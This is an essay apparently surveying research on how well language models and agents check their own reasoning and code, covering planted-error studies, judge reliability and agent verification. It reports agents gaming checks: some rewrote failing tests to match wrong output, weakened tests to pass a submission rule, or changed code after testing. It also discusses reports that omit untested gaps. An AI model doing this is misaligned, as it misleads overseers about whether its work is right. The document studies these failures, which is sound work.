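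Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer after a wrong conclusion in 55 to 78 percent of the GSM8K cases, but visibly corrected the error in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B visibly corrected it in 42.7 percent of the GSM8K cases and 81.9 percent of those on MATH-500. Counting only written corrections would therefore miss most of the recoveries in the three DeepSeek models.

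A right answer doesn't prove that the model found the error, since it could have ignored the trace and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, so that the model had only the corrupted trace, and saw the same pattern. They also saw it with new questions that could not have been in the models' training data.

Silent recovery was much rarer with natural errors. On ordinary GSM8K questions, a right answer followed a wrong conclusion in only 0.2 to 1.9 percent of all cases, partly because the models rarely reached a wrong conclusion. Among the traces that did end in a wrong conclusion, the models recovered in about 5 to 11 percent, still far below the rate for planted errors.

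Part of the gap probably arises because the researchers planted errors in every question, including the many that these models find easy, whereas natural errors are concentrated in the questions a model finds hard. A model that can easily work out the answer has a good chance of recovering from a planted error. A fairer comparison would use questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The experimenter could plant errors in the successful attempts and compare them with the failed attempts at the same questions.

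Phan and colleagues also have some evidence that planted and real errors have something in common. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between answers that followed a planted error and answers that followed correct reasoning. Adding this difference to the model's activity made it about 5 percentage points better, on one benchmark, at finding the wrong step in solutions that people had marked. The gain is small, and in a few cases the models also rejected more correct solutions, so some of it may come from a greater tendency to judge any solution wrong.

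### A judge that overlooked changed numbers

Planted errors have also exposed a weak checker that researchers relied on. A common measure of a model's ability, Pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of *k* attempts gives the right answer. A newer version, CoT-Pass@k, also requires another model to approve the reasoning, so that lucky guesses don't count. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested whether the judging model can screen out those guesses.

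Researchers took 720 solutions with correct answers from mathematics tests in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and altered each in four ways. Three judges assessed every version three times, and the majority verdict counted. CoT-Pass@k's designers used the smallest of these judges, R1-distill.

| Version of the solution | Accepted by V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
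| Untouched | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning removed | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The likelihood ratio for an acceptance depends on the kind of error. For V4-Flash, it is 5.2 (93/18) when the error is a wrong final answer, so acceptance is good evidence against that error. The ratio is 1 for a changed number in the middle, which means acceptance is no evidence against it. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 also accepted a wrong answer more often when it appeared throughout the reasoning, even though that version contained more errors, so they seem to have mainly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

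The changed numbers were a mild test. A program chose each number at random from the middle part of the solution, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used it. If the argument doesn't use a number, a judge could reasonably treat the change as a typo. Mutants that have no effect on a program cause the same problem. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the last two rows, because both versions end in a wrong answer.

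The judges did respond to some differences in the reasoning. Qwen3.6 approved 94.8 percent of the correct answers from current models, but only 61.6 percent of those from an older generation. It was responding to something that changing a number does not reproduce. This could be real gaps in the older models' reasoning or just a less polished style, and the verdicts alone can't show which.

The result still counts against the metric, because finding false numbers is part of the judge's purpose. If a checker misses obvious planted errors that matter to the answer, there is little reason to trust it to find subtler ones. A high score on easy planted errors is much weaker evidence for a checker than a low score is against it.

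### Mistakes that leave the arithmetic sound

The main objection to planted mistakes is that they are usually unlike the mistakes models make on their own. Changing a number is easy to automate, so most experiments plant false arithmetic. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) measured how often natural failures contain false arithmetic. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, answered 1,319 GSM8K questions and got 27.8 percent right. A computer algebra program then tested each equation in the model's traces and found a false one in only 32.9 percent of the failures.

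In the other 67.1 percent, every equation was true. In one question, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4 to get 41, and doubled that to get $82. The calculations are all correct, but the model had no reason to multiply the eggs by the number she ate.

The two largest groups of failures were wrong plans carried out correctly and misread questions answered correctly, which together made up 47.5 percent of the failures that Hegde classified. A detector that looked for signs such as false equations and unused quantities flagged 28 percent of the misread questions but only 12 percent of the wrong plans. It flagged wrong plans less often than correct traces, 18.3 percent of which it flagged.

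This can make a planted-error test badly misleading. Suppose a checker catches 90 percent of false equations and 10 percent of other errors. If the experimenter plants only false equations, the measured detection rate will be 90 percent. On failures with Hegde's mixture, it will be 0.329 × 0.90 + 0.671 × 0.10, or about 36 percent. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a solver that is right 80 percent of the time, a pass would appear to raise confidence in the answer to 0.97, when it should raise it only to 0.86.

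The 32.9 percent comes from one weak model on one set of questions, and Hegde does not expect it to hold for others. Stronger models make fewer slips in simple arithmetic, so false equations could well be an even smaller share of their errors, but this needs measuring. Whatever the exact share, anyone who plants a mistake has answered the earlier question of which errors are relevant, whether or not they meant to.

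An experimenter can plant the other kinds of mistakes too. To imitate a misread question, for example, the experimenter can change a condition in the question, have a model solve the changed version correctly, and attach that solution to the original. The solution will then give a wrong answer to the original question even though its arithmetic is correct.

### Errors of the right type in the wrong place

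Matching the types of error may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They tried to teach the models to catch their own errors by planting one to four errors in a fifth of the training examples, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step.

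To make the planted errors realistic, the researchers first studied the mistakes that models made in multiplication, such as failing to carry a digit, and wrote a program to imitate them. Within 10,000 tries, the program exactly reproduced between 95 and 99 percent of a set of 100 natural errors from each model.

They then cut traces just after the first error and had the models continue. Some traces contained planted errors, and others contained natural errors from a twin model trained the same way but without planted mistakes. The table shows how often the models recognized the error in three of the combinations.

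| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The first model also corrected 99 percent of the planted errors but only 40 percent of the natural ones. The gap is largest for Sudoku, but that result is weaker evidence about matching because Wu and colleagues measured the match only for multiplication.

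Their explanation is that natural errors depend on context. The program put a carrying error at a random place, where the model would usually have added correctly, while the twin model made its own in the sums that such models get wrong. When the models recognized a natural error but failed to correct it, they nearly always repeated the same wrong step.

A model can catch nearly all planted errors and none of its own. Suppose it checks 100 steps by redoing each one and rejecting any that doesn't match. It always gets 95 of them right, but on each of the other 5 it makes the same mistake every time. If an experimenter plants random errors in correct solutions, the model will reject nearly all of them, along with 5 percent of the correct steps. When it checks its own work, the only errors are in those 5 steps, and it will approve them all because it repeats the same mistakes.

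These models were very small and had been trained specifically to recognize planted errors. A model without that training may show a smaller gap. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that planted errors will measure the power to find real ones if they are realistic enough.

The position of an error in the trace also matters. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, inserted errors at different points in correct reasoning and had models continue. Late errors made the final answer wrong more often than early ones. Taşaltı and colleagues changed a number between 40 and 70 percent of the way through a solution, so that judges could not find it by checking only the beginning and end. But in Hegde's traces, about half of the failures with a false equation had one in the first step, and a detection rate for errors in the middle may not apply to those early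 errors.

### Checkers that notice the test

A software test responds to a planted fault exactly as it would to a natural fault with the same effect. But people and language models can notice that something is odd, and if they suspect they are being tested, they may look harder than usual. The experiment will then overstate their normal detection rate.

Style can reveal that an error was planted. In the audit by Taşaltı and colleagues, the version with the last quarter removed had a visible join, so some judges may have reacted to the join and not to the missing reasoning. Wu and colleagues tried using language models to write more natural errors, but the models often wrote that they were making a mistake or produced implausible errors. GPT-5 wrote the errors for Phan and colleagues, so each of the four models was continuing text it might never have written.

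The internal measurements by Phan and colleagues leave the same question open. A classifier could tell almost perfectly whether a model's final answer followed a planted error or correct reasoning. They take this as a sign that the model had detected the error, and they found that the internal measurements also differed between cases where it recovered and cases where it did not. But those comparisons did not include natural errors, so the signal could come partly from the strangeness of the inserted text.

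The frequency of errors is another clue, because in most experiments half or more of the items contain one, which is rarely true of ordinary work. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. They missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did. To measure a checker's everyday detection rate, an experimenter should therefore plant errors about as rarely as they naturally occur, although this takes many more trials.

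Suspicion doesn't always affect performance. In the study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, one group of reviewers did not know they were taking part in research, and performance did not differ significantly between the groups. An experimenter can make a similar comparison with a model by warning it in half the trials that someone may have planted an error. If the warning raises the detection rate, the model was not already searching as hard as it could. Asking the model afterwards to pick out the altered solutions would show whether it can recognize them, provided that some of the unaltered solutions contain natural errors.

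### Using natural errors instead

The most direct way to answer these objections is to replay natural errors. The experimenter finds a mistake that a model made by itself and has the model continue from there many times, as with a planted mistake. The text is then the model's own, and the error is in a place where the model tends to make one.

An experimenter has to find errors before replaying them, and the method of finding them can distort the result. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, corrects 60 straight away and misses 40. If the experimenter collects errors only from traces with wrong final answers, the sample will contain mainly the 40 that the model has already missed. The measured correction rate could then be close to zero, although the true rate is 60 percent. Tsui's natural errors were of this kind, and models rarely caught them even in a user's message. A fair sample has to include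 errors that the model went on to correct.

The error-seeding calculation also works with natural bugs when there are two testers. If the second tester independently finds 10 bugs, and the first had found 7 of them, the first tester's detection rate is about 70 percent. This estimate will be too high if both testers find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones, which is likely when both are copies of one model.

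Hegde instead left the trace alone and changed the question. A program turns the calculations in the trace into a formula, changes one number in the question, and calculates the formula's new answer. The model then answers the changed question. In the duck example, the formula gave $205 when the price rose from $2 to $5, but the model answered $450, so the trace failed the test.

Among the questions where this was possible, the method rejected 81.4 percent of the traces with wrong plans or misread questions, most of which the search for internal flaws had missed. It also rejected 45.5 percent of correct traces, largely because the model often got the changed question wrong. A pass was more useful, raising the chance that a trace was correct from 31.6 to 60.6 percent. But a trace will pass if the model misreads both versions of a question in the same way, so this method also has difficulty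 finding systematic errors.

Planting errors still takes much less work than finding natural ones. An experimenter can use a large set of planted errors to find which kinds of mistake a checker misses, and a smaller set of replayed errors to measure how far its detection rate falls on natural ones. Hegde and Wu and colleagues give good reason to do this separately for each model and task. In the multiplication experiment alone, recognition fell by about a fifth for one model and by three quarters for another, so no single correction would have worked for both.

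## Whether honest but weak checking is a third category

A low detection rate shows that a checker misses errors, but not why. The weak checker in the invented example catches only 4 of 20 wrong answers. If it is searching for errors as well as it can, it seems unfair to class it with the empty checker, which writes "let me check" and does nothing. Yet its approval is hardly more useful, since it should raise confidence in the answer only from 0.80 to 0.83. Whether the weak checker counts as genuine, a sham or something else depends on what makes a check genuine.

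### Three answers

If detection power makes a check genuine, weak checking is a low point on a single scale from useless to faultless, rather than a third category. The best argument for this view is that people who rely on a check need to know only its detection and false-alarm rates. With those rates fixed, a weak checker's approval is equally informative whether or not the checker is trying hard.

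Some useful checkers also have no motives, so the question of sincerity doesn't arise for them. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that tests the equations in a model's reasoning as the model writes them. When an equation is false, the program interrupts the model and identifies the line. It can't detect a misread question or a wrong plan, but it raised the accuracy of three open models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. On this view, the remedy for weak checking is always a better test.

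If motive makes a check genuine, an honest but weak check is fully genuine, though done badly. The best argument for this view is a comparison with lying. A mistaken witness may make the same false statement as a lying one, but nobody thinks of the mistaken witness as a mild sort of liar. A checker who tries hard and misses most errors is not a mild sort of pretender either, and Haack's sham and fake reasoners don't become honest by using good tests. On this view, weak checkers need training, and only pretenders need different incentives.

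If both power and motive count, there are four combinations, and honest weakness is one of them.

| Is the checker trying to find out? | Does its test catch most errors? | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The careful checker | Little, as long as the solver's errors stay the same |
| Yes | No | The weak checker | A better test |
| No | Yes | The accountant who tests only unwanted suppliers | Different incentives, or someone else to choose what to test |
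| No | No | The empty checker | Different incentives first, then a better test |

The best argument for counting both is that different combinations need different treatment, as with the accountant and the trainee in the earlier example. A single scale puts the weak checker close to the empty one. That is right for a reader deciding how far to trust an answer, but misleading for a manager deciding what to change.

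Power and motive both come in degrees, so any border around "honest but weak" is arbitrary, but so are the borders of many useful categories, such as "beginner". A better objection to the term "third category" is that it wrongly suggests a midpoint between genuine and sham. The table treats power and motive as separate questions, so an honest weak checker is no closer to being a sham than an honest strong one.

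### When a weak check helps

The single scale has one natural dividing point. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about where it lies in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*. The theorem concerns a model that must get *n* steps right in a row. The model proposes a right step with probability *μ*, and a checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model tries again until a step is accepted. If the checker accepts even one wrong step, the final answer will be wrong.

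The checker can make two kinds of error: accepting a wrong step, which happens at a rate of 1 − *d*, and rejecting a right one, which happens at a rate of *f*. The theorem says that checking raises accuracy if these two rates add up to less than 1 and lowers it if they add up to more. In other words, checking helps whenever the detection rate *d* is higher than the false-alarm rate *f*. The two accuracies are:

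without checking = *μ*ⁿ

with checking = [*μ*(1 − *f*) / (*μ*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *μ*)(1 − *d*))]ⁿ

The fraction in square brackets is the probability that a step is right once it has passed, calculated the same way as for a whole answer. The table applies it to a ten-step problem and a model that gets 80 percent of steps right. The table also includes a "backward" checker, which rejects right steps more often than wrong ones.

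| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accepted steps that are right | Ten-step solutions that are right | Average number of steps proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 80% | 10.7% | 10 |
| Careful | 80% | 5% | 95% | 59.9% | 12.5 |
| Weak | 20% | 1.25% | 83% | 15.8% | 10.5 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 80% | 10.7% | 20 |
| Backward | 20% | 30% | 78% | 8.1% | 13.9 |

The weak checker misses four errors out of five but still raises the share of right solutions by about half. So even for someone who cares only about power, it differs from the empty checker in kind as well as degree. The empty checker and the coin-tosser leave that share unchanged, and the backward checker lowers it.

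In the theorem, both kinds of error lower accuracy, but the model has unlimited attempts and can always try again after a false alarm. Yu and colleagues point out that when attempts are limited, false alarms do more damage than missed errors. If a rejected first attempt is a sign that the model will fail again, the false-alarm rate has to be lower still for checking to help. They also trained very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, to multiply and solve Sudoku puzzles. Checking usually improved the results, but a high false-alarm rate badly hurt those of the smallest multiplication model.

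Checking is also riskier when a wrong answer replaces a rejected right one, as in the example of the 100 answers. In that case, checking helps a solver that is right 80 percent of the time only if the detection rate is more than 4 times the false-alarm rate. For a solver that is right 98 percent of the time, the detection rate must be more than 49 times the false-alarm rate. The careful checker and the weak checker both have a ratio of 16, so either would improve the first solver's results and worsen the second's.

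In one experiment, a weak test is hard to distinguish from a bad incentive. When Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward their models for correct final answers, the models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. The researchers think this happened because rejecting correct steps used up the limited budget. The reward made the checking more lenient although it favored no particular answer, so even an unbiased checker may need a different incentive.

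### Agents that nearly always check

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows what weak checking looks like in practice. The study covered ten terminal agents, language models that work by typing commands into a computer. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times. Three language models, one of which was also among the ten agents, read the record of each attempt, marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and noted what its first round of checks then showed. The researchers replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the computer and ran the official tests to find out whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

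| What the researchers measured | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent tried to check | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Attempted checks that gave a usable result | 99.36% | 98.78–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Error signals that came from a wrong solution | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Right solutions that passed | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
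| Passed solutions that were right | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

The checks had some value even though a pass was right only about half the time. The tasks were hard, and only 31.93 percent of first solutions were right. Right solutions passed about 2.3 times as often as wrong ones (0.90 / 0.39), so a pass raised the chance that a solution was right from about 32 to 52 percent. If 80 percent of the first solutions had been right, the same checks would have raised the figure to 90 percent.

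The more capable agents had lower detection rates. GPT-5.5 got 49.24 percent of its first solutions right, and its checks exposed 49.60 percent of its errors. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, got 12.02 percent right and exposed 69.75 percent of its errors. This is probably because the small model made many obvious mistakes, such as programs that don't run, while GPT-5.5's remaining errors were subtle. A low detection rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent isn't trying.

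Most of this checking looks honest but weak. The agents ran real commands that could have exposed errors, and often did, even though the instructions built into their software did not tell them to test their work. Further work after the first complete solution raised average accuracy by 25.4 points. There would have been little reason to do that work if the aim were only to appear careful.

Two details of the method make the results harder to interpret. The judges counted any check of a required property as verification, even if the agent only confirmed that a file existed. They also counted an error as exposed if the output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent didn't notice. The unrepaired errors thus include ones that the agent tried and failed to fix, ones that it overlooked and perhaps some that it saw and ignored. Only the last group would suggest dishonesty, and the repair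 rate doesn't separate it from the others.

Luo and colleagues also tried to improve three smaller models by having a stronger model, GLM-5.2, check and repair their solutions, then training them on what it did. Their success rates rose by 9.74 to 16.85 points. This suggests that the smaller models had lacked skill, although the training could also have changed how persistently they worked. The missing skill may have been mostly in repair. GLM-5.2 exposed only 53.83 percent of its own errors, a smaller share than any of the smaller models did, but it repaired 75.68 percent of those it exposed, compared with 24 to 33 percent for the smaller models.

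### Weak tests and manufactured passes

Examining the tests themselves helps to tell weak checks from manufactured ones. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) did this in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* for programs that use finite element analysis, which calculates how an object bends or stretches by dividing it into small pieces. Six models attempted 17 programming tasks five times each in two kinds of agent software. In 249 attempts, the agent submitted a program that failed the researchers' tests.

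Three language models read the record of each failed attempt and labeled what was wrong with the agent's own checks. A fourth model decided the 145 cases where they disagreed. One attempt could receive several labels. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the labels, not part of the study.

| Problem with the agent's checks | Failed attempts | Example | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
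| Tests too narrow | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested only a perfect cube, and its program failed on a distorted shape | Weak |
| Only general consistency checks | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix, among other things, as proof that its formulas were right | Weak |
| Same error in the program and the test | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misunderstood a material property and used the misunderstanding in both | Weak |
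| Test or its interpretation changed to fit the program | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output | Manufactured |
| Program changed after testing | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote a formula after its tests had passed and didn't run them again | Careless |
| Pass conditions too loose | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected result, so an answer of zero would pass | Unclear |

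All 249 attempts included some kind of check. Narrow tests, general consistency checks or both appeared in 220 of them (88 percent), and 137 had both. Both are what one would expect from a programmer who knows some good tests but not enough of them. A symmetrical matrix is a sign that some things are right, and a program that fails this check is certainly faulty, but it is a mistake to treat passing as evidence that everything else is right.

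A test that contains the same error as the program can't detect that error, however hard the agent tries. The shared error looks honest, because an agent that believes a wrong definition will use it in both the program and the test. The small models that repeated their own multiplication mistakes had the same problem.

Changing a test until an unchanged program passes is different from weak checking, because the agent had evidence of an error and removed it. This doesn't prove bad faith, since tests are often wrong and an agent that is sure of its program will sensibly suspect the test. Kimi K3 may have believed that its new expected value was better. But that value came from a calculation that matched the program, so the revised test could no longer detect the error.

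Some agents had a reason to do this. One of the two agent programs, SimpleAgent, accepted a submission only if the latest run had finished without an error, so an agent with a failing test could get past the rule by weakening the test. If the rule had encouraged this, altered tests should have been more common with SimpleAgent, but they occurred in 17 of its 146 failed attempts (12 percent) and in 13 of 103 (13 percent) with OpenHands, which had no such rule. The choice of model seems to have mattered more. The judges found altered tests in 10 of Kimi K3's 37 failures and in none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26.

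The rule probably contributed to untested changes. SimpleAgent checked that the latest run had succeeded, but not that the agent submitted the version it had run. Fourteen of the 15 untested changes occurred in SimpleAgent. The obvious remedy is to require the agent to submit the version it tested, which needs neither better tests nor better motives.

These counts don't show how often agents check badly, because the researchers looked only at failures. If a wrong program passes the agent's own tests, those tests must have missed something. The judges also saw the correct program and the official test results, which make gaps easy to spot in hindsight. Successful attempts may have included equally narrow tests that happened not to matter. They may also have included altered tests where the agent was right to blame the test, and without those cases the researchers can't tell how often an altered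 test hides an error.

Another part of the study gives better evidence of plain weakness. Fifteen models wrote tests for programs they had not written, using only a description and without running any code. A test counted as good if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones the researchers had prepared. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of the fifteen at writing programs, with 87.1 percent right, but only 49.9 percent of its tests were good. GPT-6 Astra got slightly fewer programs right (82.4 percent), but 82.6 percent of its tests were good. The models weren't testing their own work, so a wish to approve it can't explain the bad tests.

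Hamdi and colleagues then paired Astra and Fable, with one writing the program and the other testing it. The tester couldn't see the program's text and kept its tests from one version of the program to the next. Only the tester could approve a submission. When Astra wrote and Fable tested, 92.9 percent of submissions were correct, compared with 88.2 percent when they switched roles.

In one case, Fable's first program matched a known solution to within about a hundred-billionth, but that check was far too narrow to show that the program failed with other shapes and loads. Astra found those failures, and Fable corrected the program twice. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and then the official ones.

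A separate tester with its own understanding of the task is less likely to repeat the programmer's mistake, and a programmer who can't edit the tests can't weaken them. The pair could also run code, unlike either model in the comparison above, and may have used more computing. We therefore can't tell from the improvement whether weak tests or manufactured passes had been the bigger problem.

### Checking only the most obvious part

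Narrow checking is common even when the model has nothing to gain from approval. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested models on claims with several parts. An invented example is "The drug lowered blood pressure, and it worked better in older patients." The claim is false if either half is false, but a reader in a hurry might look up only the first half.

The researchers wrote false claims in which the most obvious part was true and a less obvious part was false, usually because it misstated how several facts were related. Eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged about 200 of these claims for each of three kinds of evidence, which were clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. On every kind of evidence, every model did worse on these claims than on ordinary false ones, by 2.0 to 26.7 percentage points. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest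 drop, on charts, where it rejected 87.3 percent of ordinary false claims but only 60.6 percent of the new ones.

Liu and colleagues call this "salient-constraint checking", meaning that the model checks the most prominent requirement and accepts the claim if that one holds. To test whether the models were capable of better checking, they told Gemini 3.0 Flash to list every part of a claim and accept it only if the evidence supported all of them. The model then rejected more of the false claims but also more of the true ones, so it had become stricter without getting better at telling them apart.

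Giving the models the relevant facts separately brought no consistent improvement, but explaining how the facts fitted together helped. The main difficulty therefore seems to have been combining facts rather than finding them, which points to a lack of ability. The models also may not be "checking only the most salient constraint", since a model that examines every part but misjudges the hard one will give the same verdict as a model that stops early.

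A smaller test suggests that models don't use all their ability when they check their own answers. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, judged its own solutions to hard mathematics and science questions. A rejection counted as valid only if the model identified the actual error. Its checks were scored from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines valid rejections and valid approvals. The strict instruction, which asked for more rigor, raised the score from 0.287 to 0.347 in mathematics and from 0.218 to 0.262 in science, which is still poor.

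### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. Hardly anyone involved wants the patient to get the wrong dose, so these checks are a good place to look for checking that is honest but weak.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of how nurses follow double-checking rules. In one of them, Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses on hospital wards and found that they carried out more than 90 percent of the required double-checks, but that only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. "Primed" checks, in which the second nurse already knows what the first one found, brought no significant benefit. A model that rereads its own working is in much the same position, because it already knows the result it is checking.

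In the simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared and gave a dose of an opioid in a setting with planted errors and hazards. They found or avoided a median of 6 out of 8, but that includes easy items such as drawing up the right volume, which 95 percent did. Only 55 percent noticed the patient's recorded allergy, 55 percent that the drug was the wrong strength or form, 60 percent that the name on the wristband didn't match the record, and 63 percent that the drug had expired. The double-check had seven items, and the median participant performed one. The most common was checking the dose, which 48 percent did. Fewer than 30 percent performed any of the others.

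Some evidence favors double-checks. In the hospital audit *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, errors were less likely to be harmful when staff had double-checked the drug than when one person had checked it. But the audit only compared errors with one another, so it can't show whether double-checking prevented any. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions had missed doses, and gives a 30 percent reduction in risk. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the second check was independent, so a weak result could mean that double-checking doesn't work or that hardly anyone did it properly.

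Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip checks or do them superficially. Nurses also skip checks they consider unnecessary, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. Most of these nurses already have a good test, a list of things to check, and don't want a wrong answer. They need time, staff and a quiet place to work. This remedy is neither a better test nor a different incentive, and it may apply to models too, because an agent with limited compute also has to decide which checks to skip.

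### Telling weak checks from manufactured ones

A record of a checker's work can help distinguish honest weakness from pretense, even when we can't observe motives directly. One sign is which answers contain the missed errors. The partisan checker missed 10 errors in welcome answers and only 1 in an unwelcome one. If a checker were equally likely to miss either kind, at least 10 of 11 misses would be in welcome answers only about 0.6 percent of the time. A dozen misses can therefore be enough to reveal a strong bias, though a slight one would take many more.

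This sign is harder to use when an agent checks its own work, because approval ends the task and is therefore always the convenient result. One solution is to put the same faults in a program that the agent believes someone else wrote and compare the detection rates. Neither study of coding agents did this. A lower rate on the agent's own work would not by itself show that it favored the convenient result, since Tsui found that models overlook errors in their own replies even when they have no reason to prefer the wrong answer.

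Another sign is what the agent does to a test after it fails. Sorting failed tests into right and wrong ones, then comparing how often the agent altered each kind, is more useful than counting all altered tests, which would penalize an agent for correcting a bad one. An honest and competent agent will mostly alter the wrong ones. The new expected value can still expose an error if the agent worked it out afresh from the task description, but not if the agent copied it from the program's output.

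Altered tests can make a strong checker weak without any sign in the final report. Suppose the careful checker explains away half of its rejections, whether or not they are justified. Its detection rate falls from 80 to 40 percent and its false-alarm rate from 5 to 2.5 percent. A reader who knows only the original rates will think a pass raises confidence from 0.80 to 0.95, but the correct figure is now 0.87.

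Another sign is whether the report states what the checker did not check. GPT-5.6 Sol's test on a cube would have been a good partial check if the agent had added that it had not tried distorted shapes. A user could then have tested those shapes or avoided them. Similarly, a nurse who signs for a double-check after confirming only the dose leaves the next person to assume that someone has also checked the name and the expiry date. Zhao and colleagues warn that a record of a completed check doesn't mean the check was independent or thorough.

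Failing to mention a gap is weak evidence of dishonesty, because a checker may not know the gap exists. An agent that has misunderstood a material property can't report that it failed to test its understanding. The omission is more suspicious if the agent's notes mention an untested case that its final report leaves out.

A model could also learn to add a list of limitations to every report because readers like to see one. Comparing the list with errors found later can show whether it is informative. The warnings are useful if errors are more common in the areas the model says it did not test, but they are as empty as "let me check" if they appear on every report regardless of what the model tested.
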